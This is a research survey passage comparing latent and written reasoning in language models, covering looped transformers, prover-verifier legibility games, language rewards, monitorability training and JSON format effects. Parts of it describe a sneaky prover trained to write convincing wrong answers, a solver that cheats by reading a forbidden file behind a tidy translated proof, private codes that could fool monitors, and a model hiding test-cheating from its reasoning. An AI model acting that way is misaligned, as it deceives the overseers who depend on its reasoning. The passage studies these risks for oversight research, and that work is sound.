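The score of zero with one loop exaggerates the benefit of looping, because Huginn was trained with an average of about 32 loops and almost never with one. As a fairer baseline, Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without looping on part of the same data. It scored about 2% on GSM8K, while Huginn scored 9 to 10% at the same point in its training. The final scores of 35% and 42% come from a test in which the prompt included worked examples, so looping supplemented written reasoning there rather than replacing it.

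Looping has its own drawbacks. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so the time to generate each token grows with the number of loops, as does memory use in standard implementations. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn did as well on a conversation test when it kept stored results for only four loops, which partly solves the memory problem. However, training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, roughly nine times its size. OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text, scored 62 to 66% on the same GSM8K test.

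### Has latent reasoning caught up with text?

On small models, latent reasoning now comes close to written reasoning in accuracy and gives answers sooner. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) report that earlier latent methods were less accurate than written reasoning on models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size. Their method, LOTUS, places a block of blank positions after the question and runs the whole model over the block several times, processing all the positions in parallel. During training, each position also predicts one token of a correct written solution. The model never converts the positions into text when it answers.

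On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LOTUS scored within a point of the same model with written reasoning, and it averaged higher on other sets of mathematics problems. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster than written reasoning in bare equations and 6.9 times faster than written reasoning in full sentences. Fan and colleagues could also read most of the correct steps from the model's internal states afterwards. The model had learned the steps from text and was still computing them, but all at once.

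*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) compares how long several methods take to answer one question on one processor. Its own method, which refines latent thoughts in a few steps, kept 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. The best earlier methods kept 94% at twice the speed or 91% at 3.9 times the speed.

These comparisons measure time, not computation. LOTUS saves time by working on many positions at once, but a model that does this can finish sooner while doing as much arithmetic or more. A fair test would match computation too, as Sprague and colleagues asked for in tests of direct answering. *CHASE* (2026) does match computation, but it compares looped models with deeper ordinary ones, not with written reasoning. The deeper models predicted text better, while the looped ones, which had fewer parameters, did about as well on average on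 the tasks.

These results also don't show that any leading commercial model reasons this way. Coconut, Huginn and LOTUS ran on models with at most 3.5 billion parameters, and their success on school mathematics may not carry over to long and varied problems. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from Redwood Research, supports a proposal that AI companies disclose how far their designs allow latent reasoning. It gives a way to measure *opaque serial depth*, the longest run of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Looping the layers or feeding internal states back as input increases this depth.

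*MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested latent reasoning on a puzzle that words describe badly, where such reasoning might be expected to help most. The solver moves cars out of the way so that a red one can leave a crowded car park, and the cars' odd angles make the picture hard to put into words. A model trained to mix latent visual tokens with its written reasoning did better than much stronger models on some of the easier puzzles, but hardly better than the same model trained with text alone. On the hardest level, it fell nearly to chance.

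They also replaced the picture with a list of every car's coordinates, size and direction, which people would find very cumbersome. With the list, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as five human volunteers did with the picture. Text suited the models on this puzzle, so a task being hard to describe isn't enough reason for a model to stop using words.

### Can written steps hold back a practised model?

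Beilock found that the same instruction slowed footballers when they used their practised right foot but not their weaker left one. A test of models that met this demanding standard would take a model that had learned to work without writing out its steps and make it write them out again.

Hao and colleagues came close to this. They varied how many steps their trained ProsQA model handled as continuous thoughts before writing out the rest, and kept its weights the same throughout. The fewer steps it wrote, the more accurate it was. But the model had spent longer practising without text than practising full written solutions, so it may just have been bad at writing by then. The comparison with the footballers is also inexact, because they kept dribbling while they reported on their feet, whereas writing replaced the model's silent method with a different one.

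The separately trained models also fit the human pattern on ProsQA. A model trained without written steps scored 76.7%. Training with written steps raised accuracy to 98.2% if the steps were later removed, but only to 77.5% if the model kept writing them. On GSM8K, the model that kept writing steps did better, scoring 42.9% against 30.0% for the one that stopped. Written steps therefore helped during training on both tasks, but continuing to write them hurt performance only on ProsQA, and the model was already old when Hao and colleagues tested it.

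The simplified formula from Wu and colleagues shows how the pattern could arise. The model in the earlier example has a 2% chance of a wrong sub-problem at each step and an 80% chance of a calculation error when it works in a single step. A model twice as capable would halve that 80% to 40%. Going from one step to 24 raises the weaker model's accuracy from 20% to 27% but lowers the stronger model's from 59% to 41%. The best number of steps also falls by half, from between four and five to about two.

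That prediction assumes that a more capable model is no better at setting up sub-problems. If the 2% also fell to 0.5%, the stronger model would do best with about four steps, and it would score less than a point lower with 24 steps than with one. Some of the best current models can follow 1,000 room swaps without a mistake, so their error rate per step can be very low, at least when each step is simple.

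The measurements on Qwen2.5 partly agree with the formula. The accuracy gap between the best and longest chains widened as the models grew, but weaker models had less accuracy to lose on these problems, which would widen the gap somewhat anyway. The comparison was also between long and shorter chains, and the largest model still did best with four written steps rather than none.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) groups questions by how well a model already handled them, which is closer to the comparison of practised and unpractised feet in human studies. Training a small Qwen3 model to reason more briefly improved its accuracy on questions it had been getting right between a quarter and half of the time, where a long chain of reasoning had often led it away from a right answer. The training made little difference on questions the model almost always failed. The human pattern would instead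 predict the largest gain on questions the model had mastered, though scores there have little room to rise.

Robots would allow a closer comparison with athletes, because a robot that stops to write can miss the ball. Researchers could teach a robot two movements using written reasoning, then train it to perform just one of them without text, and finally make it write during both. If writing worsened the movement it had learned to do without text and improved the other, the robot would show the same pattern as the footballers.

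## What does it cost to make a model's reasoning readable or checkable?

In the best-known experiment, a model trained to write solutions that a weaker model could check got about 60% of school mathematics problems right, while one trained only for correct answers got about 80%. Much of that gap may arise because the model had to use the same text to find the answer and to show that it was correct. A second model can rewrite finished solutions with almost no loss of accuracy, but the rewritten version may not show how the first model found the answer. In the few measurements available, keeping the original reasoning readable has either lowered accuracy by at most a few points or made the chain of thought longer. The drawbacks have been far larger when researchers made a model's internal calculations readable.

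### A prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues built their training method around a game between two language models. The larger one, the *prover*, writes solutions to school mathematics problems. The smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how convincing each solution is.

The prover's prompt assigns it one of two roles. In both, it should write a solution that convinces the verifier, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky role matters because a verifier trained only on unintentional mistakes might learn to rely on superficial signs of quality, such as a confident tone.

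The game runs in rounds:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover gets a different set of problems and a randomly chosen role, and writes several solutions to each problem.
3. A program checks the final answers, and the verifier scores the solutions. Reinforcement learning then makes the prover more likely to write solutions that fit its role and convince the verifier.
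4. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The game is designed to produce two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any sneaky prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner's team proved that, in an idealized version of the game, an outcome is stable exactly when it has both properties. Real training only approximates this, and nobody can test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

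A solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the batch average. If the score is above average, the reward is the difference between the two when the solution fits the prover's role, and minus that difference when it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1. For example, if the verifier gives four solutions from the helpful prover scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5. The first two solutions get 1.5 and 0.5 if they fit the role, or −1.5 and −0.5 if they don't, and the last two get −1.

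| Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward if correct | Reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

For the sneaky prover, the last two columns swap places. Under this scheme, a correct solution that the verifier gives a low score gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for an incorrect solution that scores slightly above average. The researchers put persuasiveness first because training went worse when the reward put correctness first. This choice may add to the loss of accuracy, since it penalizes correct solutions that the verifier can't follow.

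### What the game achieved

For comparison, the team trained the same prover by rewarding only correct answers. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

Next, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, from a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones. On solutions from the correctness-only training, they became slower and less accurate as that training went on. On solutions from the game's helpful prover, they improved from round to round, and by the end they judged these about as well as solutions the model wrote before either kind of training. Although the game never rewarded the prover for being clear to people, training against a small verifier seems to have produced text that people could also check.

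The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One problem asks how many gallons of paint are needed to cover 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. The answer is three, but the sneaky solution miscalculates 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 and concludes that four are needed. In a pilot study, contractors caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds. This result is uncertain because only ten people took part and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements.

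The size of the verifier also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the two models were the same size, the prover was accurate but its solutions were hard to check, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have fixed these problems.

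The helpful prover was more accurate than the model it started from but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%, a legibility tax of 20 points.

Whether a checkable model is worth its lower accuracy depends on what happens to wrong answers. In an idealized case, a user who can't spot errors accepts 20 wrong answers in every 100 from the more accurate model. A user who can spot every error accepts none from the checkable model, but has to solve 40 of the 100 problems another way. Real readers fall between these extremes, as the contractors did.

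Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may overstate the trade-off. The prover's chain of thought was also its proof, so it could not do rough work separately that might have led to a correct answer. The same model also played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, using different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because learning to be sneaky interfered with it. The experiment used only one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions, so the trade-off could be larger or smaller on other problems.

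### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee divided the work between two models. They trained a *solver* only to get answers right, then froze its weights. A *translator* then rewrote each of the solver's solutions in a form the verifier could check, keeping the same final answer.

The rest of the game is much as before. The helpful translator loses reward if it changes the solver's answer or makes a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, and it sees the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

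The solver and translator both started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the verifier started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The table shows their accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9 |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3 |

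Translation lost one correct answer in 1,024. But this was almost guaranteed, because the training rewarded the translator for copying the solver's answer, and the translator did so 99.8% of the time. Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, and there is little evidence that they are. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first.

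The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the benefit of translation, because the prover in that game had to write its proof immediately, while the solver could write up to 2,048 tokens in any form before the translator started. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the prover's lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the legibility tax.

A fairer test would let the ordinary prover reason privately before writing its proof. If that removed most of the gap, the lack of private reasoning would be the main cause, and a single model could be both accurate and checkable. If the gap remained, it would be better evidence that accuracy and checkability interfere with each other during training.

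### Does a translated proof show how the model got its answer?

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" when its final answer matches the solver's. That is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because it ignores how the solver reached the answer.

Suppose a solver finds the answer to a problem in a file it shouldn't have opened, and writes that down. The translator can still be rewarded for producing a tidy derivation of the same answer, and the verifier has no grounds to reject it. A valid derivation is enough to confirm that the answer is right, but finding out whether the solver cheated requires reading the solver's own text.

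Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a proof without the false starts that led to it. Readers don't mind, because they want to know whether the theorem is true. But an overseer checking an AI system for misconduct cares about the reasoning that a cleaned-up account would omit.

Kirchner and colleagues also treat explaining how the model reasoned as a separate goal from legibility. They suggest training a translator, partly because training pressure on the chain of thought itself might teach a model to hide its intentions. On this argument, translation could even help monitoring, because it leaves the original reasoning unchanged.

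That benefit disappears if developers discard the original or if nobody can read it. The correctness-only prover shows that the second is a real risk. People might then be able to check the translator's proofs but not understand the reasoning behind them.

Translation also works only if someone can justify the answer in words. Kirchner's team gives the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't explain. The legibility tax on such a task might be very large, or the concept might not apply.

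### Keeping to one language

One simple way to keep a model's original reasoning readable is to reward it for using the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* sets this reward equal to the share of words in that language, so 150 out of 200 words gives a reward of 0.75. DeepSeek added this to the model's other rewards, which meant that a correct answer with mixed-language reasoning still earned a reward, but a smaller one than if all the reasoning had been in the intended language.

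DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model kept to one language at a stable rate with the reward, but did so less and less without it as training continued. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and made programming scores slightly lower. This is the cleanest comparison of its kind, because the two versions differed only in the reward. However, it covers one fairly small model and one narrow aspect of readability, since text entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

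*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss of accuracy with a different method. The researchers studied QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that mixed Chinese and English in 77% of its answers to Chinese versions of competition problems, switching about seven times per problem. Blocking English words lowered its accuracy on these problems by 5.6 points.

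Mixing languages could help in several ways. For example, the English word "undefined" has a precise mathematical meaning and takes one token, while the usual Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. But on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li's team think the model tended to switch to English, which usually helps but hurt its performance on material it had learned better in Chinese.

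The difference in method may explain why performance fell more here than in DeepSeek's experiment. DeepSeek's model could adjust to the language reward during training, whereas QwQ had learned to reason in two languages and was suddenly restricted to one. Some of QwQ's drop may therefore come from the sudden change, as can happen when a prompt restricts the format of an answer, rather than from any lasting advantage of mixed reasoning.

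Li and colleagues also cast some doubt on whether the language reward reduced language mixing in DeepSeek's full-sized model. In their tests, 27% of answers to Chinese prompts mixed languages when the model was trained with the reward, compared with 11% for the earlier version trained without it. DeepSeek had reported the opposite pattern. Li's team always took the model's most probable next token, which may explain why their results differ from DeepSeek's.

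People who use less common languages may face a bigger problem, because they may have to choose between reasoning they can read and reasoning that works well. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that, as reinforcement learning continues, models drift back to reasoning in the language that dominated their original training, and that performance in less common languages suffers badly.

### How readable is reasoning already?

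To measure how making reasoning readable affects a model's performance, researchers need a way to score readability. Emmons and colleagues have a language model score legibility on a 0-to-4 scale and coverage on a similar one. The coverage scale runs from none of the necessary steps to all of them, and a 2 means several important steps are missing.

The legibility and coverage ratings are independent. A complete argument in a language the user doesn't know would score 0 for legibility but could score 4 for coverage. Clear English text with half the steps missing would score high for legibility and low for coverage. If a model's response to a multiple-choice question states that the answer was a guess, it gets full marks for coverage, because nothing is left out.

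The researchers scored only chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard problems. On an easy problem, a model might not need its chain of thought, so the text might not show how it reached the answer. On a problem the model gets wrong, muddled text might only reflect the model's failure to solve it. The researchers also damaged good chains of thought to test the ratings. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility scores to half the maximum or less, and deleting steps lowered coverage.

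They then scored five models that were among the strongest available in 2025. The table gives the averages as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

These scores show that strong models can write reasoning that a capable reader can follow, even though the solutions in Kirchner's experiment were unintelligible. Reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't necessarily make reasoning unreadable, and developers often add other training, as DeepSeek did with its examples of conversational reasoning. The scores don't show whether the same models would have performed better if their developers had ignored readability, because no such versions were available to test.

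They also depend on a strong reader, since the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that other measures also rely on AI judges. For example, Jose (2025) had a judge look for meaningless text. A strong judge may fill gaps in the reasoning without noticing them, while the weaker models that developers might use as cheap monitors could fail to follow it.

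To test this, Roytburg's team gave two small language models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and had them finish the problem. They repeated this with increasingly long openings and averaged the small models' accuracy to get a score they call *transfer utility*. A higher score means the reasoning helps weaker models more. They compared 12 reasoning models, using only problems that all 12 had solved.

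GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 models but ranked eleventh for how much it helped weak readers, even though it scored 99.7% for legibility with a strong judge. Its reasoning was fairly short, and it may have skipped steps that Gemini could supply but a small model could not.

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models tend to help weak readers least, and report a correlation of −0.39. Their own rankings support this only weakly. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third for helping weak readers. Across the 12 overall rankings, the correlation is about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The models also came from different companies and differed in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison can't show that making a model more accurate makes its reasoning less readable.

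### Training a model to reveal more of its reasoning

Developers also want reasoning to be short, because every token costs money and takes time. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, examined how shortening reasoning affects its readability and whether further training can restore what is lost.

They first trained GPT-OSS 120B on graduate-level science questions. It earned a reward for correct answers and paid a penalty for long responses whenever all its attempts at a question were correct. To measure monitorability, they used a newer AI judge to rate legibility (*L*) and coverage (*C*) as Emmons's team had, and combined the ratings:

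monitorability score = √(*L* × *C*)

If the text is perfectly clear but scores only 1 for coverage, its overall score is √(4 × 1) = 2, below the ordinary average of 2.5. The lower score reflects the fact that clear text is of limited use to a monitor when most of the reasoning is missing. After 200 steps of compression, the score on science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

The repair relies on *mutual information*, which here measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's output beyond what the question already reveals. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain is:

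reward = (1/*T*) × [ln *p*(output after its own chain) − ln(average *p* of that output after every chain)]

*p* is a probability and *T* is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose a model writes four chains, and the first leads to the one-token answer "B". The model gives "B" a probability of 80% after that chain and 40%, 20% and 20% after the others. The average across all four is 40%, so the first chain makes "B" twice as likely as average and scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A vague chain that could have come before any of the answers would score about zero.

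On its own, this reward could lead a model to write "the weather is fine" whenever it was going to answer "B". The model could then infer the answer from text that is uninformative to a human reader. To discourage such private codes, Anwar and colleagues added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain, which pushes the model to choose more informative text without changing what the text means. They also capped the reward for the most informative quarter of chains so that training would concentrate on the rest.

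The method uses no human labels or monitor feedback. Avoiding monitor feedback matters because a model rewarded for satisfying a particular monitor could learn to fool it.

The table shows the effects on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and competition mathematics (AIME). The repair results come from the looser of two penalty settings.

| Measure (%) | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
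|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original model | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Accuracy after compression | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Accuracy after repair | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |
| Lost monitorability recovered | 56.3 | 42.4 | 23.6 |
| Token savings kept | 80.2 | 82.2 | 72.5 |

The repair recovered between a quarter and a little over half of the lost monitorability while keeping most of the reduction in length. Accuracy rose slightly on all three tests, so there was no sign of a legibility tax. The AIME gain was measured on only 60 problems and could be chance.

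Shortening the reasoning lowered the model's AIME score by 19 points, although Anwar's team call the effect of compression on performance slight. Shortening also made the model harder to monitor. In this experiment, then, the more readable reasoning was longer but also more accurate.

The size of the recovery is somewhat uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods, the paper gives the repaired model a score of 3.47 on the science questions, below the 3.48 reported for the compressed model. If the repair worked as reported, the two sets of scores can't be on the same scale.

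The evidence that the training helps with real monitoring tasks is better. The researchers applied it to an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, then had a small monitor read part of the model's reasoning and predict whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. Guessing would score 50%. With the training, the monitor's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one set of requests and by 3 to 5 points on two others.

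They also tried it on a model that often cheated on programming tests and rarely mentioned this in its reasoning. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The share of problems the model solved honestly also rose, from 11.2% to 48.6%, so the training had partly replaced the cheating instead of only exposing it. This is a poor test of the downsides of making reasoning readable, because the model's behaviour changed along with its text.

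### Paying in length instead of accuracy

Making a model easier to monitor can require more computation even if the model loses no accuracy. This extra computation could be called a *monitorability tax*, by analogy with the legibility tax.

Anwar and colleagues provide a rough measure of how their training affects accuracy and the length of a model's reasoning. When they applied it to the original, uncompressed GPT-OSS 120B, accuracy on the science questions hardly changed (50.4% before, 49.6% after), but the average chain of thought grew from 71 sentences to 115, or about 60%. With the stricter penalty, it grew to 81, or about 14%. A smaller model's reasoning about ethical dilemmas roughly doubled in length.

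The extra text is worth generating only if a monitor can learn something new from it. The researchers looked for passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer. Before the training, 42% of the large model's chains on the science questions had at least one such passage, compared with 45% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge may rate a longer explanation as more complete even if it doesn't contain more of the reasoning that determines the answer.

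Developers who report only accuracy will miss the extra computation that readable reasoning requires. They could also hide it by giving the readable model a larger token budget than the model it is compared with. A fair comparison would hold either accuracy or computation equal and compare the models on the other.

### Making the internals readable

Written reasoning can leave things out, and latent reasoning never appears in the text, so some researchers try to make the calculations inside a model understandable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, covers several methods for making models understandable from the start, including weight-sparse training.

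A model's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary model, nearly all weights are non-zero, so each part connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

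The researchers then looked for the *circuit* behind each of 20 simple tasks, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

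In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has just nine connections. One part detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that record to where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao's team reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The team predicted the failure from the circuit before seeing it, which is a stronger test of their understanding than producing a plausible description.

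A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this, but they don't expect sparse models to match the leading models. They also struggled to keep the circuits simple in models with more than a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Increasing a model's size can ease this trade-off. Making a model of a given size sparser made it easier to understand but less capable, while making it larger with the same number of non-zero weights improved both interpretability and capability. The researchers have also begun training sparse models to mirror parts of ordinary ones, which could make some behaviours understandable without replacing the ordinary model.

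The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones. For high-stakes decisions, she urged people to use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her case is strongest for data with a modest number of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, where simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. She also objected that a separate explanation may misdescribe how the opaque model works, and a translated proof has the same weakness.

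Her argument is much harder to apply to language models, because they work with raw text and nobody has found a short set of rules that can do the same job. Sparse models are a step towards what she recommends, but so far they need at least 100 times the computation to match an ordinary model's ability.

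## When is a measured cost an artifact of the test?

A test can make written reasoning look harmful, or hide real harm, if its scoring, length limit or baseline affects the conditions with and without reasoning differently. In the two best-known disputes over such tests, the critics found faults, but part of the original result still held.

### Replies that the scorer can't read

Suppose a model reasons in text on 100 questions, and the scoring program can't find an answer in 20 of its replies. The model gets 64 of the other 80 questions right, or 80%. If the program counts unreadable replies as wrong, it reports 64% accuracy. Now suppose that when the model answers directly, every reply is readable and 75 are right. Reasoning appears to lower accuracy by 11 points, although the model's accuracy on the readable reasoned replies was 5 points higher than when it answered directly.

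The 80% may be misleading too, because a model may fail to finish its reply on the hardest questions, and leaving those out inflates its score. The true score is 64% if all 20 unreadable replies were wrong and 84% if all were right. Until someone reads them, reasoning could be anywhere from 11 points worse than direct answering to 9 points better.

### Does asking for JSON make a model reason worse?

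Software often needs a model's reply in a fixed format. The most common is JSON, which puts labelled fields inside braces, such as one for the reasoning and one for the answer. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that such formats make models reason worse. Their tasks included Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "nrdn", and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

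The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three conditions. In the first, the model replied in ordinary text. In the second, the researchers prompted it to reply in JSON with particular fields. In the third, they switched on "JSON mode", a setting that makes the model produce JSON.

| Model | Last Letter: text / JSON requested / JSON mode | GSM8K: text / JSON requested / JSON mode |
|---|---|---|
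| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 / 25.2 / 1.8 | 76.6 / 49.3 / 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 / 77.0 / 0.7 | 89.3 / 89.2 / 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 / 28.0 / 7.6 | 74.7 / 48.9 / 65.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.7 / 56.7 / not tested | 86.5 / 23.4 / not tested |

Some of these losses come mostly from missing reasoning rather than from the formatting itself. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 put the answer before the reasoning in every Last Letter reply. It was therefore answering without a chain of thought, which mostly explains its score of 1.8%.

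Claude scored 23.4% on GSM8K largely because the scoring program couldn't read 60% of its JSON replies. Depending on how many of those replies were right, its accuracy was between 23.4% and 83.5%, which is 3 to 63 points lower than in ordinary text. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields, Claude scored 87.0%, slightly better than in ordinary text.

Unreadable replies can't explain every drop in score. Llama's Last Letter score fell by 42 points when the prompt asked for JSON, even though the program could read more than 99.8% of those replies. Formats also improved scores on some tasks that required choosing from a list. When Gemini had to pick a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, it scored 41.6% in ordinary text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues think JSON mode helped by limiting the answers the model could give.

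Kurt wrote the reply *Say What You Mean* for .txt, a company whose software forces models to follow a format, so he had a commercial interest in the result. The company has since announced a structured output service. But Kurt used the original team's recorded data and published his code, so others can check his criticisms.

His strongest point is that the prompts were not equivalent. The ordinary-text prompt specified how to format the reply. The JSON-mode prompt he found for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe the tool, mention JSON or name the fields.

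Kurt also rescored one set of recorded plain-text replies to the Last Letter task. A program that accepted only the exact wording in the prompt scored the model at 35%. The original team had used a second language model to find the answers, which gave 57%, and a more flexible program of Kurt's gave 61%. The strict program had rejected replies such as "The answer is AAA R." because of the space.

The choice of scorer can change which model looks better. In the original team's check on GSM8K, Llama 3 scored higher than GPT-3.5 when a strict program graded the replies (46.9% to 43.7%), but lower when a language model graded the same replies (55.7% to 75.5%).

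Kurt then reran the tasks on Llama 3 8B and found structured output slightly ahead on all three: 78% to 77% on GSM8K, 77% to 73% on Last Letter, and 44% to 41% on a shuffled-object tracking task. The Last Letter difference is six questions out of 150 and could easily be chance. More importantly, the prompt that scored 73% already asked for JSON, so that comparison tests only the effect of enforcing JSON, not of asking for it.

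Kurt's rerun casts doubt on the largest losses reported for Llama, but it covers only one model. A blog post, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, reports the opposite result for a Gemini model, which scored 97% on the shuffled objects task when it answered in ordinary text and 86% when it had to use a JSON structure.

### Separating the request from the enforcement

Enforcement software blocks any next token that would break the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) isolated its effect by giving models the same prompt with the blocking on and off. They tested ten models with JSON and three other formats.

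They first had to fix their scoring program, which missed right answers on the MATH-500 competition problems, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10". These misses were more common in structured replies. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average drop in score from using a format shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original drop came from the scorer.

The rest of the accuracy loss looks real for the six open-weight models. A format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of 144 comparisons with ordinary text and raised it in 4. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 56% to 92% without making answers more accurate, which is further evidence that unreadable replies weren't the main problem.

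Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when the prompt merely asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when the software enforced XML, another labelled format. It sometimes wrote phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers.

In theory, blocking invalid tokens can't make a right answer less likely if the reasoning stays the same. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the final answer. Suppose that after some reasoning, a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, a 20% chance of giving a wrong one in the right format, and a 20% chance of writing something unreadable. Blocking the unreadable options raises the chance of a right answer to 60/80, or 75%.

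The proof assumes the format allows the right answer. It also counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error, so some of the gain may come from making answers easier to score. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea, enforcing the format did at least as well as using the same prompt without enforcement. The most consistent gains came from also restricting the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters, which gives the model a hint.

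*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite of the *Format Tax* result. Asking three models for JSON had effects on accuracy ranging from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss, while enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points. Both results may be right for the models tested. The 25.3-point loss is also consistent with the proof if enforcement changed the reasoning as well as the answer.

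These studies agree more on the remedy. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer in ordinary text and convert the answer afterwards. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports the same recovery whenever models reason freely before formatting their answers, and attributes some of the losses to models running out of tokens. The remaining loss comes mainly from reasoning and formatting at the same time. The prover in Kirchner's experiment similarly had to find an answer and make it checkable in the same text.

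### Puzzles too long to write out

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four puzzles at different sizes. It reported that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. On the smallest puzzles, versions without a thinking mode did about as well or better.

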